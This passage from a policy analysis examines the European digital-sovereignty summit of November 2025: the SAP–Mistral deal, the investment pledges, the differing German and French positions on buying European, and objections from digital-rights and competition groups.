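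The companies have working products. Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* describes a support chatbot that SAP already runs on Mistral's models, and plans to automate public-sector purchasing next. This is a supplier's account of its own success, but it makes the technical side of the November plan look feasible, though the contract turned out to be harder.

The framework agreement had not been signed by mid-2026, and in late September the magazine Der Spiegel reported that it was still outstanding. On 9 October the newspaper Die Welt reported that the German government had confirmed its withdrawal from the project, according to 环球网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the German coverage. A government spokesperson said that Berlin had no current plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the cooperation on their own. Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom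 Tisch*, published on a German hardware site, reported that the framework agreement was off the table. SAP said only that its work with Mistral was unchanged.

A few days later the digital ministry contradicted the reports, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026). The ministry said that it had not withdrawn, that the cooperation was continuing as before, and that the federal government still backed European AI.

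In an answer to parliament, the government said that it had no binding framework agreement with SAP and Mistral. It had signed only a letter of intent in November 2025 to explore closer cooperation, as the Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026) reported on 3 December. This helps explain the October quarrel. The ministry had never been under an obligation, so it could deny leaving the project. But the government had publicly promised a binding contract and now had no purchase planned, which is why newspapers could report a retreat.

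The answer covers only the German side, and a letter of intent doesn't rule out a later contract. Neither the German government nor Mistral explained the change. Die Welt suggested that new competition might be the reason, since the German AI company Aleph Alpha had merged with Cohere of Canada and was also seeking business from German public offices. This is possible, but the only support for it is the newspaper's guess.

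### New money, planned money and cooperation

The 12 billion euro total does not show how much companies invested because of the summit. Most of it is Schwarz Digits' investment in Lübbenau, which the summit did not prompt. The summit gave the company a good date for its ground-breaking ceremony, but by then it had already cleared the old power station and recycled more than 20,000 cubic metres of concrete and stone, work that requires a decision well in advance.

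The table sorts the main announcements on that basis. "New" means only that the sum was first presented in Berlin, since companies may have agreed on the underlying deals earlier.

| Announcement | Sum | Type | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz data centre in Lübbenau | €11 billion | Already planned | Under construction; shells of two modules complete in August |
| 18 partnerships of the EU AI Champions Initiative | About €1 billion | Presented as new; probably includes extensions of older partnerships | No public breakdown; total unconfirmed |
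| Nextcloud | €250 million over five years | Partly new | Actual spending unconfirmed |
| SAP's sovereign cloud and AI programme | Over €20 billion | Existing programme, apparently outside the 12 billion | Expansion in France under way |
| SAP and Mistral with the two governments | None | Cooperation | German letter of intent, no binding agreement |
| Bleu and Delos | None | Cooperation | Commitment signed; shared facilities unconfirmed |
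| SAP and Capgemini | None | Cooperation | Signing of the planned agreement unconfirmed |
| Mercedes-Benz, Allianz and the defence companies | None for individual deals | Purchases, joint development and a joint venture | Results unconfirmed |

At most, a little over €1 billion of the €12 billion was new, and nobody outside the initiative can say how much of that was investment. The smaller deals may have succeeded without public confirmation, since companies seldom publish what they pay software suppliers. A successful contract between Allianz and Parloa, for example, might leave little public trace.

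### Pledges since the summit

The Schwarz Group announced a second large data centre on 27 August 2026, in Dummerstorf near Rostock. It wants to invest up to 5.6 billion euros in the 240-megawatt site by 2033, according to Schwarz Gruppe's *Geplante Milliarden-Investition in Infrastruktur und Digitalisierung*. The state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania is contributing up to 120 million euros, about 2 percent of the total. The announcement came nine months after Merz's speech, so the investment is not part of his figure.

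Dummerstorf would cost about 23 million euros per megawatt, against 55 million in Lübbenau, though the same group is building both. One likely explanation is that the Lübbenau figure includes far more computing hardware. At an assumed 30,000 euros each, 100,000 GPUs would cost 3 billion euros. If the 11 billion for Lübbenau includes a similar amount, a good part of the biggest investment in European sovereignty will go to an American chip company. The difference could also come from later building phases, and the group hasn't published a breakdown for either site.

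When Techzine reported on the Dummerstorf plans, the centre still lacked its final permits and the choice of chips was open. The centre will first serve the supermarket group's own needs, such as orders, payments and customer loyalty programmes, so the group will be the first organisation to become less dependent on American clouds. Part of the capacity is for outside customers. The investment is safer because the owner is also a guaranteed customer.

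At an investment conference in Versailles on 1 June 2026, SAP pledged up to a further 300 million euros for France, covering direct investment as well as spending on sales, operations and customer support (SAP, 2026). A software company has sales, operations and support costs wherever it does business, so the total isn't comparable with the price of a data centre. The most concrete part is a cloud region with three data centre sites in Paris, which SAP aims to open in the first quarter of 2027.

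SAP wants the SecNumCloud qualification for that region, which the French cybersecurity agency awards to cloud services that meet its security requirements. SAP says it could become the first provider from outside France to obtain it. The company presents Bleu and Delos as a shared European framework in the same release, but it doesn't mention a joint situation centre or any exercise between them. LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026) reports that SAP's full range won't be available in SecNumCloud-qualified environments until 2029.

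## The German case for stronger suppliers in an open market

Merz and Wildberger want to reduce dependence by helping European companies become good enough for customers to choose them. Their government proposes fewer rules, more private capital and a state that buys from European suppliers, while keeping the market open to American ones. Jarzombek described this to the Bundestag committee as a "market-liberal" understanding and contrasted it with France's reliance on industrial policy. He thought other European governments differed in the same way, and that Europe would need both approaches to create a common market.

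### Choice as the aim

A customer has the real choice that Wildberger wants if at least two products are good enough to use and it can realistically leave its present supplier. By this standard, an office is sovereign if it picks Microsoft after a fair comparison and could leave again, but not if it stays because its files and habits leave it no way out. Banning American products would take away one option without adding another. Bavaria's digital minister, Mehring (2025), defines sovereignty in *Statement zum Europäischen Souveränitäts-Gipfel* as the freedom to choose between capable European solutions and strong international offers.

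Wildberger had made the same argument a month before the summit, in Reuters' *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says* (2025). He said that Europe had to build its own infrastructure without turning away from American providers completely. In Berlin, Merz said that Europe did not want to build virtual walls, as Hallam and Jones report.

Merz's phrase "where achievable" keeps the goal realistic. Europe can't replace American AI chips soon, for example, and a government that promised independence in everything would spread its money thinly and fail. Merz named AI, quantum technology, cloud computing and microelectronics as the fields where Europe needs more capabilities of its own. But nobody has said who decides what is achievable, so a ministry that would rather not change its software can call the alternative unrealistic.

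The government also distrusts suppliers that depend on state protection. In *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz zum Auftakt der Hightech-Agenda Deutschland* (2025), the official text of a speech he gave three weeks before the summit, Merz rejects "dirigiste" funding, in which the state directs industry. A company that sells only to ministries can survive for years with a product that private companies would not buy. Jarzombek doubted that a wholly state-owned company such as ZenDiS, which coordinates the eight firms behind openDesk, could bring software to private customers.

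The state's remaining role is to improve conditions for business. Merz called for a "radical simplification" of regulation and said he would put data security ahead of data protection. Jarzombek told the committee that the government had already cut the cost of bureaucracy by three billion euros, and that Wildberger hoped to cut another five billion. The government was also preparing a data-centre strategy with easier grid connections, cheaper electricity and fewer requirements, including those on reusing waste heat. Paperwork is a greater burden for a start-up than for Google, so reducing it should help the start-up more. But Google gets the same relief, and the evidence on the net effect is disputed.

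An open market also needs enforced rules, and Jarzombek wanted the Digital Markets Act to stop companies from using a monopoly in one market to gain another. He complained of past "Schweinereien" (roughly, dirty tricks) in the IT industry, citing Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player with its Windows operating system. The German position is therefore more interventionist than the talk of simplification suggests, at least towards companies that are already dominant.

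### What dependence costs

"Digital sovereignty has costs, but the costs of digital dependence are even higher," Merz said at the summit, according to AFP. A customer that switches suppliers for the sake of sovereignty has to move its data, retrain its staff and perhaps put up with a weaker product for some years.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is expensive and risky. Jarzombek said that "we" spend hundreds of millions a year on Microsoft licences. A supplier may also cut off access, or a foreign government may threaten to make it do so in an unrelated dispute. Merz expected this risk to persist, saying in September 2025 that the United States no longer observed rules and that the change would outlast the next election (Murray, 2025, *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US*).

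His claim works like the case for buying insurance. Switching is worthwhile if its extra yearly cost is lower than the mark-up a captive customer pays, plus the damage from losing access multiplied by the yearly chance of losing it. If a cut-off would cost a company 50 million euros and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the company should be willing to pay up to 500,000 euros a year to avoid it, before counting any mark-up.

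AFP reports no estimate of this kind from Merz. The damage could be large. In Bitkom's *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025), 57 percent of companies say they could survive for a year at most without digital imports. But that figure covers imports from every country, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an American cut-off. Merz is probably right about hospitals and power grids, where losing a system could be ruinous, but much less clearly right about an advertising agency's image software.

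Even if he is right about the country as a whole, a single company may have good reason to stay with its current provider. It would pay for the move, while part of the benefit, a stronger European supplier and more competition, would go to others. Sometimes senior managers have not considered the question. Jarzombek told the committee that he had asked someone the day before why their product ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and was told that someone on the technical side had decided it. He wanted senior managers to make such decisions.

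Merz's question about the "master key" is meant for these managers. Whoever holds the master key to a purchased system can lock the customer out, read its data, withhold updates or end the service. The holder may not be the supplier that signed the contract. Delos, for example, relies on Microsoft for updates. Merz told journalists that every investment is a decision for or against digital sovereignty, heise online reports.

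Merz also said that he did not want to exclude anyone who keeps the rules. This is hard to reconcile with the master key, because an American provider can obey every European law and still be able to switch a customer off. If obeying the law is enough, the provider can stay in the market and keep the key. But if the rules for sensitive systems forbid outsiders from holding it, many American offers would fail even though the market is formally open. This choice matters more to a hyperscaler than anything else in the speech, and Merz did not say which he meant.

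### The state as anchor customer

Months before the summit, in March 2025, CDU, CSU and SPD negotiators promised to make the state an anchor customer "for the digital economy", in a draft published as Portal Sozialpolitik's *AG 3* (2025). The phrase does not limit the promise to European firms, but the negotiators did want officials to check whether European providers already had affordable solutions, and to exclude untrustworthy providers in a legally secure way. The emphasis had moved towards European suppliers by November, when the Chancellor announced that the federal administration would increasingly rely on digital products and services from Europe, according to the German Federal Chancellery.

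A large public contract, unlike a grant, forces a young supplier to make its product work for thousands of demanding users. The supplier can then sell the improved product to manufacturers. Merz pointed to defence, where the state is already this kind of customer, and wanted it to be one elsewhere too.

A three-digit million amount is at least 100 million euros, twice what Nextcloud pledged to spend each year on its expansion. Losing that revenue would barely affect Microsoft, but a European maker of office software could grow considerably with it.

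However, Merz can commit only the federal administration to being an anchor customer, and much of the German public sector is outside it. Rebecca Lenhard, a Green member of the committee, asked Jarzombek whether the government would try to stop the states from spending money from a special federal fund on Microsoft licences. He replied that the ministry talked to the states and relied on "good karma", but that the decision was theirs.

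When Sonja Lemke of the Left party asked how anyone would know whether the summit had strengthened sovereignty, Jarzombek said the aim was a larger share for European products in the central markets. He gave no target or date, but market share can be measured, unlike most of what the governments signed.

### Exporters and users of American software

The German position suits German industry. Carmakers and machine builders sell a great deal to the United States, so they would suffer if Washington answered a European digital measure with tariffs. In June 2026 Merz told industry's annual conference that there was reason for cautious optimism about its two themes, resilience and sovereignty, partly because the European Parliament had approved the tariff deal with the United States (Bundesregierung, 2026). This makes sense to exporters, because secure access to American customers makes them more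 resilient. But it also means that the government has something to lose whenever it annoys Washington over digital policy.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Germany, a lobby group, says companies that operate across the Atlantic employ about 1.6 million people on both sides. The figure doesn't show how many of those jobs a digital dispute would endanger, but it suggests that many employers have reason to avoid one.

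Companies that run on American software have a different worry, since a sudden ban would hurt them before it hurt the seller. They support digital sovereignty more than any particular way of achieving it. Of the 605 companies that Bitkom (2025) surveyed, 94 percent agreed that Germany urgently had to strengthen its digital sovereignty, while 62 percent agreed that "we" need European hyperscalers. Companies could agree without committing to buy anything, so even the lower figure probably overstates how many would move to a European cloud at a higher price.

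German suppliers have an interest too. SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits could all win contracts from a state that prefers European products. SAP also sells Microsoft's services through Delos, so it would gain little from a complete break with American technology. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they help explain why the government prefers encouragement to compulsion. Encouragement lets German suppliers gain the state as a customer without forcing anyone else to change.

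### How far Merz moved towards Macron

At the press conference, Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses in public procurement, and he supported joint purchasing projects across borders. This was a concession for a politician with his view of markets, but his own plan hardly works unless the law lets officials count European origin, or something close to it, in a bidder's favour. Otherwise, established American products will often win on price and features.

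Macron went further than Merz and treated the matter as one of loyalty, wanting customers to choose a European solution wherever one exists. Lescure had said that morning that France did not want a general ban on American providers either, so the disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns European products that are somewhat worse or more expensive than their American rivals. Macron would still buy them. Merz would like them to improve until they match their rivals, and he left open how much worse or more expensive a product he would accept in the meantime.

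He held back more clearly on the platform levy, which his coalition agreement provides for. The coalition had not decided whether it should be a tax or a levy, or what it should apply to. International platforms can book much of their profit in other countries, beyond the reach of a domestic profit tax, so governments usually charge revenue earned in their own country instead. Under German law, tax revenue goes into the general budget, whereas a special levy has to serve a purpose connected with those who pay it.

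By postponing the question of American reactions, Merz kept the levy as an option without starting a quarrel. The delay also suits exporters. Officials apply a purchasing preference one contract at a time, often with little publicity, whereas a levy would fall on a few well-known American companies. A levy alone would also not give any customer a better European product, which is what the German approach is meant to achieve.

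### The case in November 2026

Merz returned to the subject on 2 November 2026 at the Digital Summit, the German government's conference on digital policy. He called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*). He said Germany should aim to develop and run its own technology across the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, and admitted that this would take an enormous effort.

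A year earlier he had limited the goal to what was achievable. Now it included chips, the layer where Germany is furthest from supplying itself. Yet in the same speech he said that Germany must avoid becoming "entirely dependent on third parties", a much lower standard that a country could meet while buying most of its technology abroad. The two statements leave the government a lot of room to decide how much Germany should supply itself.

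Merz also said that only leaders in technology can be sovereign, as quoted in *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a commentary by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. In 2025 he had wanted Europe to lead in innovation so that it could compete. Making leadership a condition of sovereignty is a stronger claim and a less convincing one, because by Wildberger's definition a customer who has two decent products available and can switch suppliers has a real choice, even if the world's best product comes from California.

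The most practical change concerns AI models. The government now follows what Leisegang (2026), in *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, calls a dual strategy. German companies are to use the leading American models as a bridge while Germany develops competing models. The argument for using American models now is strong, because companies without the best available AI could lose business to foreign competitors and then have less money to spend on European models later. The digital-rights group objects that German governments have pursued such strategies for decades while dependence on American firms kept growing. Companies that build their products around one American model may find it too expensive to leave by the time a European one is ready. The strategy therefore depends on contracts and software that make switching easy from the start.

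The language about partners also changed. In 2025 the market was to be open to anyone who followed the rules. In 2026, after a trip to Singapore, Japan and South Korea, Merz spoke of working with like-minded governments and named Canada and France. This is compatible with an open market, but political trust now matters as well as compliance with the rules.

Germany still welcomed American capital. At a summit in October 2026, companies including Amazon and Nvidia pledged to invest more than 225 billion euros, according to economy ministry figures in Stanciuc's report. That is almost 19 times the sum Merz and Macron had announced, though Stanciuc doesn't say how much is for digital technology. The government also wants to quadruple Germany's AI computing power by 2030. That would help European developers, but if Amazon owns the data centre and Nvidia makes the chips, Merz's question about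 the master key applies to both companies.

Merz told the Digital Summit that politics should respond to AI with care and move at the pace of human life. But in a report published the same day, his government's AI task force, a German body separate from the Franco-German one, said Germany had at most 18 months to take the main decisions.

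## The French case for preferring European suppliers

Macron spoke after Chancellor Merz and agreed with much of his speech, including that sovereignty costs money, but less than dependence, according to *Europe does not want to be the technological “vassal”* (2025), an account of the summit by the French digital industry association Numeum. They disagreed mainly about timing, because Macron wanted customers to start buying European now, wherever a decent product exists.

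### The keynote, step by step

Macron said that Europe "doesn't want to be the client of the big entrepreneurs" or of American and Chinese "solutions". It wanted to design its own, and he called this "a refusal of being a vassal", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Macron urges Europe to cut reliance on US, Chinese tech giants* (2025). The official film of the day, published by BMDS (2025), includes the client remark in the same words. TRT World's *Germany, France push EU to secure digital sovereignty* (2025) gives a smoother, probably paraphrased version of the vassal remark.

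A medieval vassal owed service to a lord and couldn't simply leave. Customers normally can, so the comparison fits a ministry locked into one supplier much better than a start-up that rents a server by the hour. Macron was thinking of whole countries, which he said could not stake their economies on the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), still less "the whole functioning of your democracy".

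He then said that the Chinese have "a Chinese exclusivity" and the Americans "a very strong American preference". Europe, he argued, is open to companies from anywhere, and only the EU does not favour its own.

This matters more for software than for most goods because nearly all the cost comes before the first sale. If an office program costs 100 million euros to develop and almost nothing to copy, the development cost per user is 100 euros with one million users and 10 euros with ten million. A company that can count on its home market therefore has a lower cost per user when it expands abroad, and a European competitor may never find enough customers to match it.

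Macron then said that if the Americans and the Chinese have all the champions, Europe may have the world's best rules but "we won't be regulating anything". Taken literally, this is wrong. The EU can regulate foreign companies because they want to sell to its 450 million consumers. In April 2025 the Commission fined two American companies under the Digital Markets Act, Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million.

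A weaker version of the claim is convincing. A regulator can't credibly threaten to shut out a service that hospitals and ministries can't replace, and the provider's home government may retaliate, as Trump threatened to do in August. At Toulon, Macron had already said that sovereignty also needs "the players and the industrial solutions", Agence Europe reported.

He concluded from this that "we have to innovate before regulating." He had just complained that Europe had put the regulation of "our domestic players" first. He was not asking Europe to leave foreign platforms alone. But he faced the same difficulty as Merz, since relief meant for Mistral will usually help Google too, and he did not explain how to avoid that.

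The last step was European preference, which he wanted as "our guiding principle, starting with public procurement". Numeum reports that he also wanted it to cover private purchases "where quality solutions exist". That condition makes the demand more moderate than the word "vassal" suggests. It also has the same weakness as Merz's "where achievable", because a purchasing officer who prefers Microsoft can reject the European product as not good enough.

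Macron also had other measures in mind, such as deeper capital markets, more computing capacity and training. He warned that foreign laws could apply to sensitive European data if it stayed on non-European platforms.

"Adoption is the new race," he said. A week later, at an AI conference in Paris, he told public authorities and industry that "we have to stop being naïve" and that they should support European AI systems, according to Science|Business.

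### What the ministers added

Lescure had set out the same principle that morning, but he wanted European preference "in public procurement and regulation". Procurement law governs only public buyers and certain utilities, whereas industry rules can also restrict which suppliers private companies use. According to heise online, Lescure said there are providers that Europe cannot allow to perform important functions, and gave the financial market as an example. Under such a rule, a bank might have to avoid certain suppliers for some systems even if it was satisfied with them.

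He paired this with enforcement of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The two policies can complement each other, because enforcement stops a dominant company from shutting competitors out and a preference for European suppliers gives those competitors their first customers.

Numeum also quotes him asking for "funding, retention of European capital, earmarking of public orders, data protection". Earmarking would normally mean reserving contracts for European bidders, which is much stronger than preferring them. But it may only mean steering orders toward them here, because the text reads like a translation from French.

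Le Hénanff spoke in Berlin on the panel about simpler rules, where the French and German positions were close. Her role in the policy on European preference is clearer from her ministry's work. In *Maitriser le numerique pour rester souverains*, Courbe (2026), writing as head of the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises, sets out the French strategy. He attributes it to the commitment of both ministers and says its main elements are control of critical technologies, wider use of AI, and European preference.

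According to Assemblée nationale records, a deputy asked the government in autumn 2025 what tools it had to use public purchasing to support French AI companies. The deputy noted that France was seeking a European preference in Brussels and said the months before the Commission's expected proposal would be decisive. The industry minister, Sébastien Martin, answered for Le Hénanff, who was away.

In 2026 she and David Amiel, another minister who had spoken in Berlin, testified under oath before a parliamentary inquiry. According to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale, the chair was worried about personal and industrial data flowing to AI systems from outside Europe, and asked how to make private companies aware of the problem sooner. Preference for European suppliers in public procurement does little about this problem in private companies, since they can still buy from any supplier.

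### Children, platforms and democracy

Part of Macron's speech was about teenagers rather than industry. He said European teenagers spend four to five hours a day on social networks, where a handful of companies control the algorithms that select what they see. TRT World's *Macron calls the online world 'Wild West' for European teenagers, urges measures* (2025) reports that he blamed the platforms for exposing them to bullying, pornography and harm to their mental health. He said governments had in effect given foreign companies "exclusivity over our teenagers' digital lives". France was then considering a social media ban for children under 15.

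Macron then extended the argument to adults. He focused on how content is selected for an audience, whereas free speech is usually understood as protecting speakers, above all from the state. He argued that the result is "a Wild West, not free speech" if a few companies make that selection by a hidden method and ignore laws that citizens have voted for.

The argument for openness is strong, because a society can hardly judge whether its public debate is fair if nobody outside the company knows why some posts reach far more people than others. The argument for letting governments influence which posts people see is weaker, because governments have their own interest in what voters see. Macron reportedly demanded closer oversight of algorithms, firmer enforcement of existing law and better protection of minors.

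None of these requires a European supplier. A French-owned social network could use the same algorithm to keep teenagers online just as long. Numeum treats the subject as a matter of "cognitive sovereignty", but it supports Lescure's point about enforcement much more than the case for European preference. In the same speech, Macron asked for fewer rules for companies trying to grow and stricter ones for platforms that already reach most of the population. The EU can write a law that makes this distinction, since the strictest duties in the DSA apply only to services with at least 45 million users in the EU.

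### An old demand and its record

French governments worried about American computers long before cloud computing. In 1964 the American company General Electric took over the struggling French computer maker Bull, and the US government held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which brought French firms together in a national computer company. By 1976 that company had merged with Honeywell-Bull, in which an American firm held a large stake.

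France tried again in 2012, committing up to 75 million euros of public money each to two sovereign cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither found enough customers, and the telecoms companies behind them, Orange and SFR, absorbed them within a few years. This failure supports the case for European preference as much as it weakens it. The state had paid to create a supply and then bought too little of it. But customers stayed away partly because the American services were better, and an obligation to buy European would have left them with worse services.

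Macron has been giving speeches on the subject since 2017. In April 2024, in *French President delivers speech on Europe at the Sorbonne*, he recalled that European sovereignty had once seemed a very French idea and had since spread across the continent. A month later, in Germany, he called for a "Buy European" policy and an EU budget twice as large (Nussbaum and Nienaber, 2024, *‘Buy European’ and double EU budget to combat US and Chinese competition*). Naegelen, a centrist deputy, had already asked for a preference pact in public contracts in 2022, arguing in the written question *Souveraineté numérique* that the great powers had pursued determined industrial policies for more than 20 years.

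French critics mostly accept the goal and complain about the results. The Institut Thomas More (2025), a conservative think tank, published an audit of Macron's digital record a month before the summit. The institute calls public purchasing a neglected strategic lever and describes its history as "voluntary dependence". It also finds the state's digital administration fragmented and without direction.

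The same audit gives the government an excuse, because it describes European competition law as designed to prevent any national preference in technology. France can't lawfully favour a French bidder over a German one in larger contracts, so it has to seek a preference at European level, where other governments can block it. Still, the French state's 2019 decision to put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud can fairly be called "voluntary", because no European law required it.

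CNLL (2026), which represents French open-source companies, made a similar complaint about the joint paper of June 2026. It objects that the two governments took seven months to adopt ideas that were already public in autumn 2025, including the Commission's sovereignty framework for cloud services. The paper also states that it creates no obligation to invest and no extra public spending. CNLL calls the result doctrine rather than an instrument. CNLL is not neutral, since its members would gain from binding rules, but the paper's wording supports the criticism. Germany shares the responsibility because the paper was joint.

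The most workable French proposal for European preference comes from industry. The CNI, a national council that advises the government on industrial policy, wants the preference to be demanding but limited to strategic sectors. It wants the EU to phase it in as European products mature, and to apply it consistently in regulation, subsidies and public purchasing. A town hall would not have to buy a bad product in the first year, and investors would know that demand was coming. The drawback is that companies in every sector will claim that theirs is strategic.

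Before the 2024 European elections, economists at the OFCE, a research institute at Sciences Po in Paris, studied a preference for European suppliers in public digital purchasing. They stressed that it is difficult to use procurement for industrial policy, because a purchasing office then has to build up an industry as well as get a good service at a reasonable price. They put more weight on robust regulation to make European companies competitive.

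### How far China and the United States favour their own

Macron's comparison fits China well. Article 10 of China's government procurement law requires public bodies to buy domestic goods and services unless these are unavailable or unreasonably expensive. Seven weeks before the summit, Beijing announced a further price advantage for domestic goods, starting in January 2026. Officials deduct 20 percent from the price of a domestic product before comparing bids, so it can cost up to 25 percent more than a foreign one and still win on price.

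China's practice is stricter than its law when it comes to computers. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of processors and operating systems that it considered secure enough for official use, and all of them were Chinese. Foreign cloud companies can serve customers inside China only through local partners.

Macron's word "exclusivity" is close to accurate for sensitive public systems in China, but slightly overstated overall. The price advantage depends on where a product is made, so a European company with a factory in China can qualify, and foreign technology remains common in private Chinese firms.

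His argument is weaker when applied to the United States. The Buy American Act of 1933 does favour domestic goods. When a federal agency compares bids, it generally adds 20 percent to the price of a foreign product if the competing American bidder is a large company, and 30 percent if it is a small one. A manufactured product generally counts as domestic if it is made in the United States and at least 65 percent of the cost of its components is for components made there.

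But Congress has exempted commercial information technology from this restriction since 2004, so an agency can buy ordinary European office software without the surcharge. The United States and the EU have also opened many larger public contracts to each other's suppliers under a World Trade Organization agreement, although the United States excluded some computing and telecommunications services. SAP has sold to the US government for decades, and the US Army has used its software to run its accounts.

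American preference in the digital field works mostly by other means. Cloud providers that work for the Pentagon generally must keep its data on American soil, and federal security approval takes time and money that a small foreign company may not have. In 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four are American, but they were also the obvious candidates on size and experience, so the result alone does not prove favouritism.

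The EU is also less open to foreign suppliers than Macron suggested. Since 2022 it has been able to restrict bidders from countries that close their own public contracts to Europeans. The Commission first used this power in June 2025, against Chinese makers of medical devices.

If Europe copied the American purchasing rules, OVHcloud would gain very little, because those rules barely affect commercial software. A preference strong enough to move ministries away from Microsoft would go well beyond the limits American law places on SAP. Macron can still defend such a preference, but he needs to argue from dependence rather than fairness. Europe depends on American suppliers far more than the United States depends on European ones, so the two sides face very different risks when they buy from each other.

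### Where Paris and Berlin differed

The day after the summit, Europe.Table's *Sovereignty* (2025) noted that the two governments disagreed on some points. The table lists the differences visible on 18 November.

| Question | Paris | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| When should the state buy European? | Wherever a good product exists, as a guiding principle | The state should be a good customer for European providers; Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses |
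| What should private companies do? | Choose existing European products, as a matter of loyalty | Decide for themselves, but consider who holds the "master key" |
| Should foreign suppliers have access to every field? | No general ban, but Lescure would keep some providers out of important functions | Merz did not want to exclude anyone who keeps the rules |
| How far should sovereignty go? | Macron spoke of refusing vassalage and set no similar limit | "In those areas where it is possible and achievable" |
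| What comes first in EU digital law? | Lescure stressed enforcing the DSA and the DMA | Wildberger stressed simpler rules |
| Should large platforms pay a special tax? | France had taxed their revenue at 3 percent since 2019 | The coalition was still discussing a levy |
| How should Europe prepare for outages? | Agreement and security mechanisms at European level | Sovereign workplaces in the federal administration |

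The first three rows matter most to suppliers because they concern who gets a contract. The fifth row shows mainly a difference of emphasis, since the two governments had jointly asked for both simpler rules and a wider DMA. Blankertz observed that innovating before regulating was a slogan of the whole summit.

Macron had wanted European preference to be Europe's guiding principle, but France and Germany left it out of the joint results they reported to the Council of the European Union two weeks after the summit.

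## The objection from digital-rights and competition groups

Merz and Macron disagreed about when a public office should buy European, but both expected Europe to depend less on American suppliers as its own companies grew. Digital-rights groups, anti-monopoly campaigners and open-source software makers also want less dependence, but they think the summit chose the wrong means, because a European company can grow for years without reducing the power of Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

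Founders and chief executives filled much of the summit's programme with pitches, and politicians addressed the audience as the industry they hoped to support. The day after the summit, Blankertz objected that large American companies invest in such firms, supply them and buy them. A state that chooses a European start-up may therefore be sending part of its money to the American company it wanted to avoid.

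### How Google can gain from a European start-up

Suppose a young company in Leipzig writes software for planning hospital operations. Google gives it 100,000 euros of free cloud credits, so the founders build the product on Google's databases and AI services. When the credits run out two years later, the company stays and starts paying because moving to a European cloud would mean rewriting part of the product. It then wins a contract worth one million euros a year from a hospital group that wants a European supplier. If hosting costs a fifth of that, Google receives 200,000 euros a year. Google may also hold shares in the company, and if the product does well it can try to buy the rest, which would make the hospitals Google's customers without their having chosen it.

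Rock, in *How big tech expands market power under the radar*, describes Google's free credits and mentoring as a way to draw start-ups into using its technology, which they then find costly to leave. Europe has also lost control of a leading AI developer through a takeover. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, when Britain was still in the EU, and DeepMind went on to develop Gemini, Google's main AI system.

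In *Google's hidden empire*, Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) used a commercial database of private deals to try to measure how common these ties are. They count over 250 acquisitions and 5,899 investments by Google up to 2024, more investments than Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft made together. Blankertz's figure of more than 6,000 companies comes from these counts. Google bought 39 companies in 2014 and only 3 in 2024, but it now makes more than 600 investments a year. Competition authorities mostly examine takeovers, so they rarely look at these smaller ties, and they have seldom looked at Google's takeovers either. Since 2004 the European Commission has reviewed four of Google's acquisitions, not including DeepMind.

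The number is a worldwide count, so only some of the companies are European. More than half of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024 came through Google for Startups, a programme that often provides credits, grants or advice and takes no shares. "Empire" is too strong a word for those companies, because Google can't collect profits from a firm in which it owns nothing, although it can earn hosting fees for years.

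Even a real shareholding may give an investor little influence. Microsoft invested 15 million euros in Mistral in 2024 and sells Mistral's models on Azure, but ASML invested 1.3 billion euros the following year and became the largest shareholder. Blankertz's argument is stronger for suppliers and takeovers than for the thousands of small investments.

### Would European companies behave differently?

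Blankertz also asks whether European companies would behave differently from American ones if governments rolled back regulation and gave venture capital a larger role. Venture capital funds usually have to return money to their investors after about ten years, so they want the companies they back to grow fast and then be sold or listed on a stock exchange. A company under that pressure has good reason to collect as much data as the law allows and to make it hard for users to leave, wherever it is based.

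The case of SAP makes the worry plausible. Two months before its chief executive spoke in Berlin, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether SAP made it unfairly hard for customers to change the provider that maintains their SAP software. The suspected conduct is very close to what European governments complain about in Microsoft, though an investigation is not a finding of guilt.

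European ownership still offers some protection, because the US government has much less power over a company whose owners, staff and servers are in Europe, and is less able to cut off its customers. It doesn't protect those customers from high prices, surveillance or contracts they can't leave, which depend more on how the company makes its money and what the law forbids.

### Rights and enforcement

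Michal Czerniawski makes the objection in legal terms on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog. He accepts that Europe needs better technology of its own, but argues that the signatories of the Berlin declaration neglected sovereignty in the legal sense, "the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law", in favour of chips, clouds and AI models.

He argues that a company caught between two conflicting laws will probably obey the one that is more credibly enforced. If American authorities demand data that EU law protects, a promise to protect it helps only if the company fears the European regulator at least as much.

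He cites a Canadian case, *The King v. OVH Canada*, in which a court upheld an order for the French cloud group OVH to give customer data to the police. The data was stored outside Canada, some of it in France. OVH is one of the companies that Europe hopes will replace American providers. Buying from a European provider therefore doesn't settle which country's law applies, especially if the provider also does business abroad.

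Czerniawski thinks basing digital laws on fundamental rights would strengthen Europe's position. The EU applies many of these laws to foreign companies, which Washington calls overreach. A rule that protects privacy as an internationally recognised human right is easier to defend against that charge than one that appears to protect European industry.

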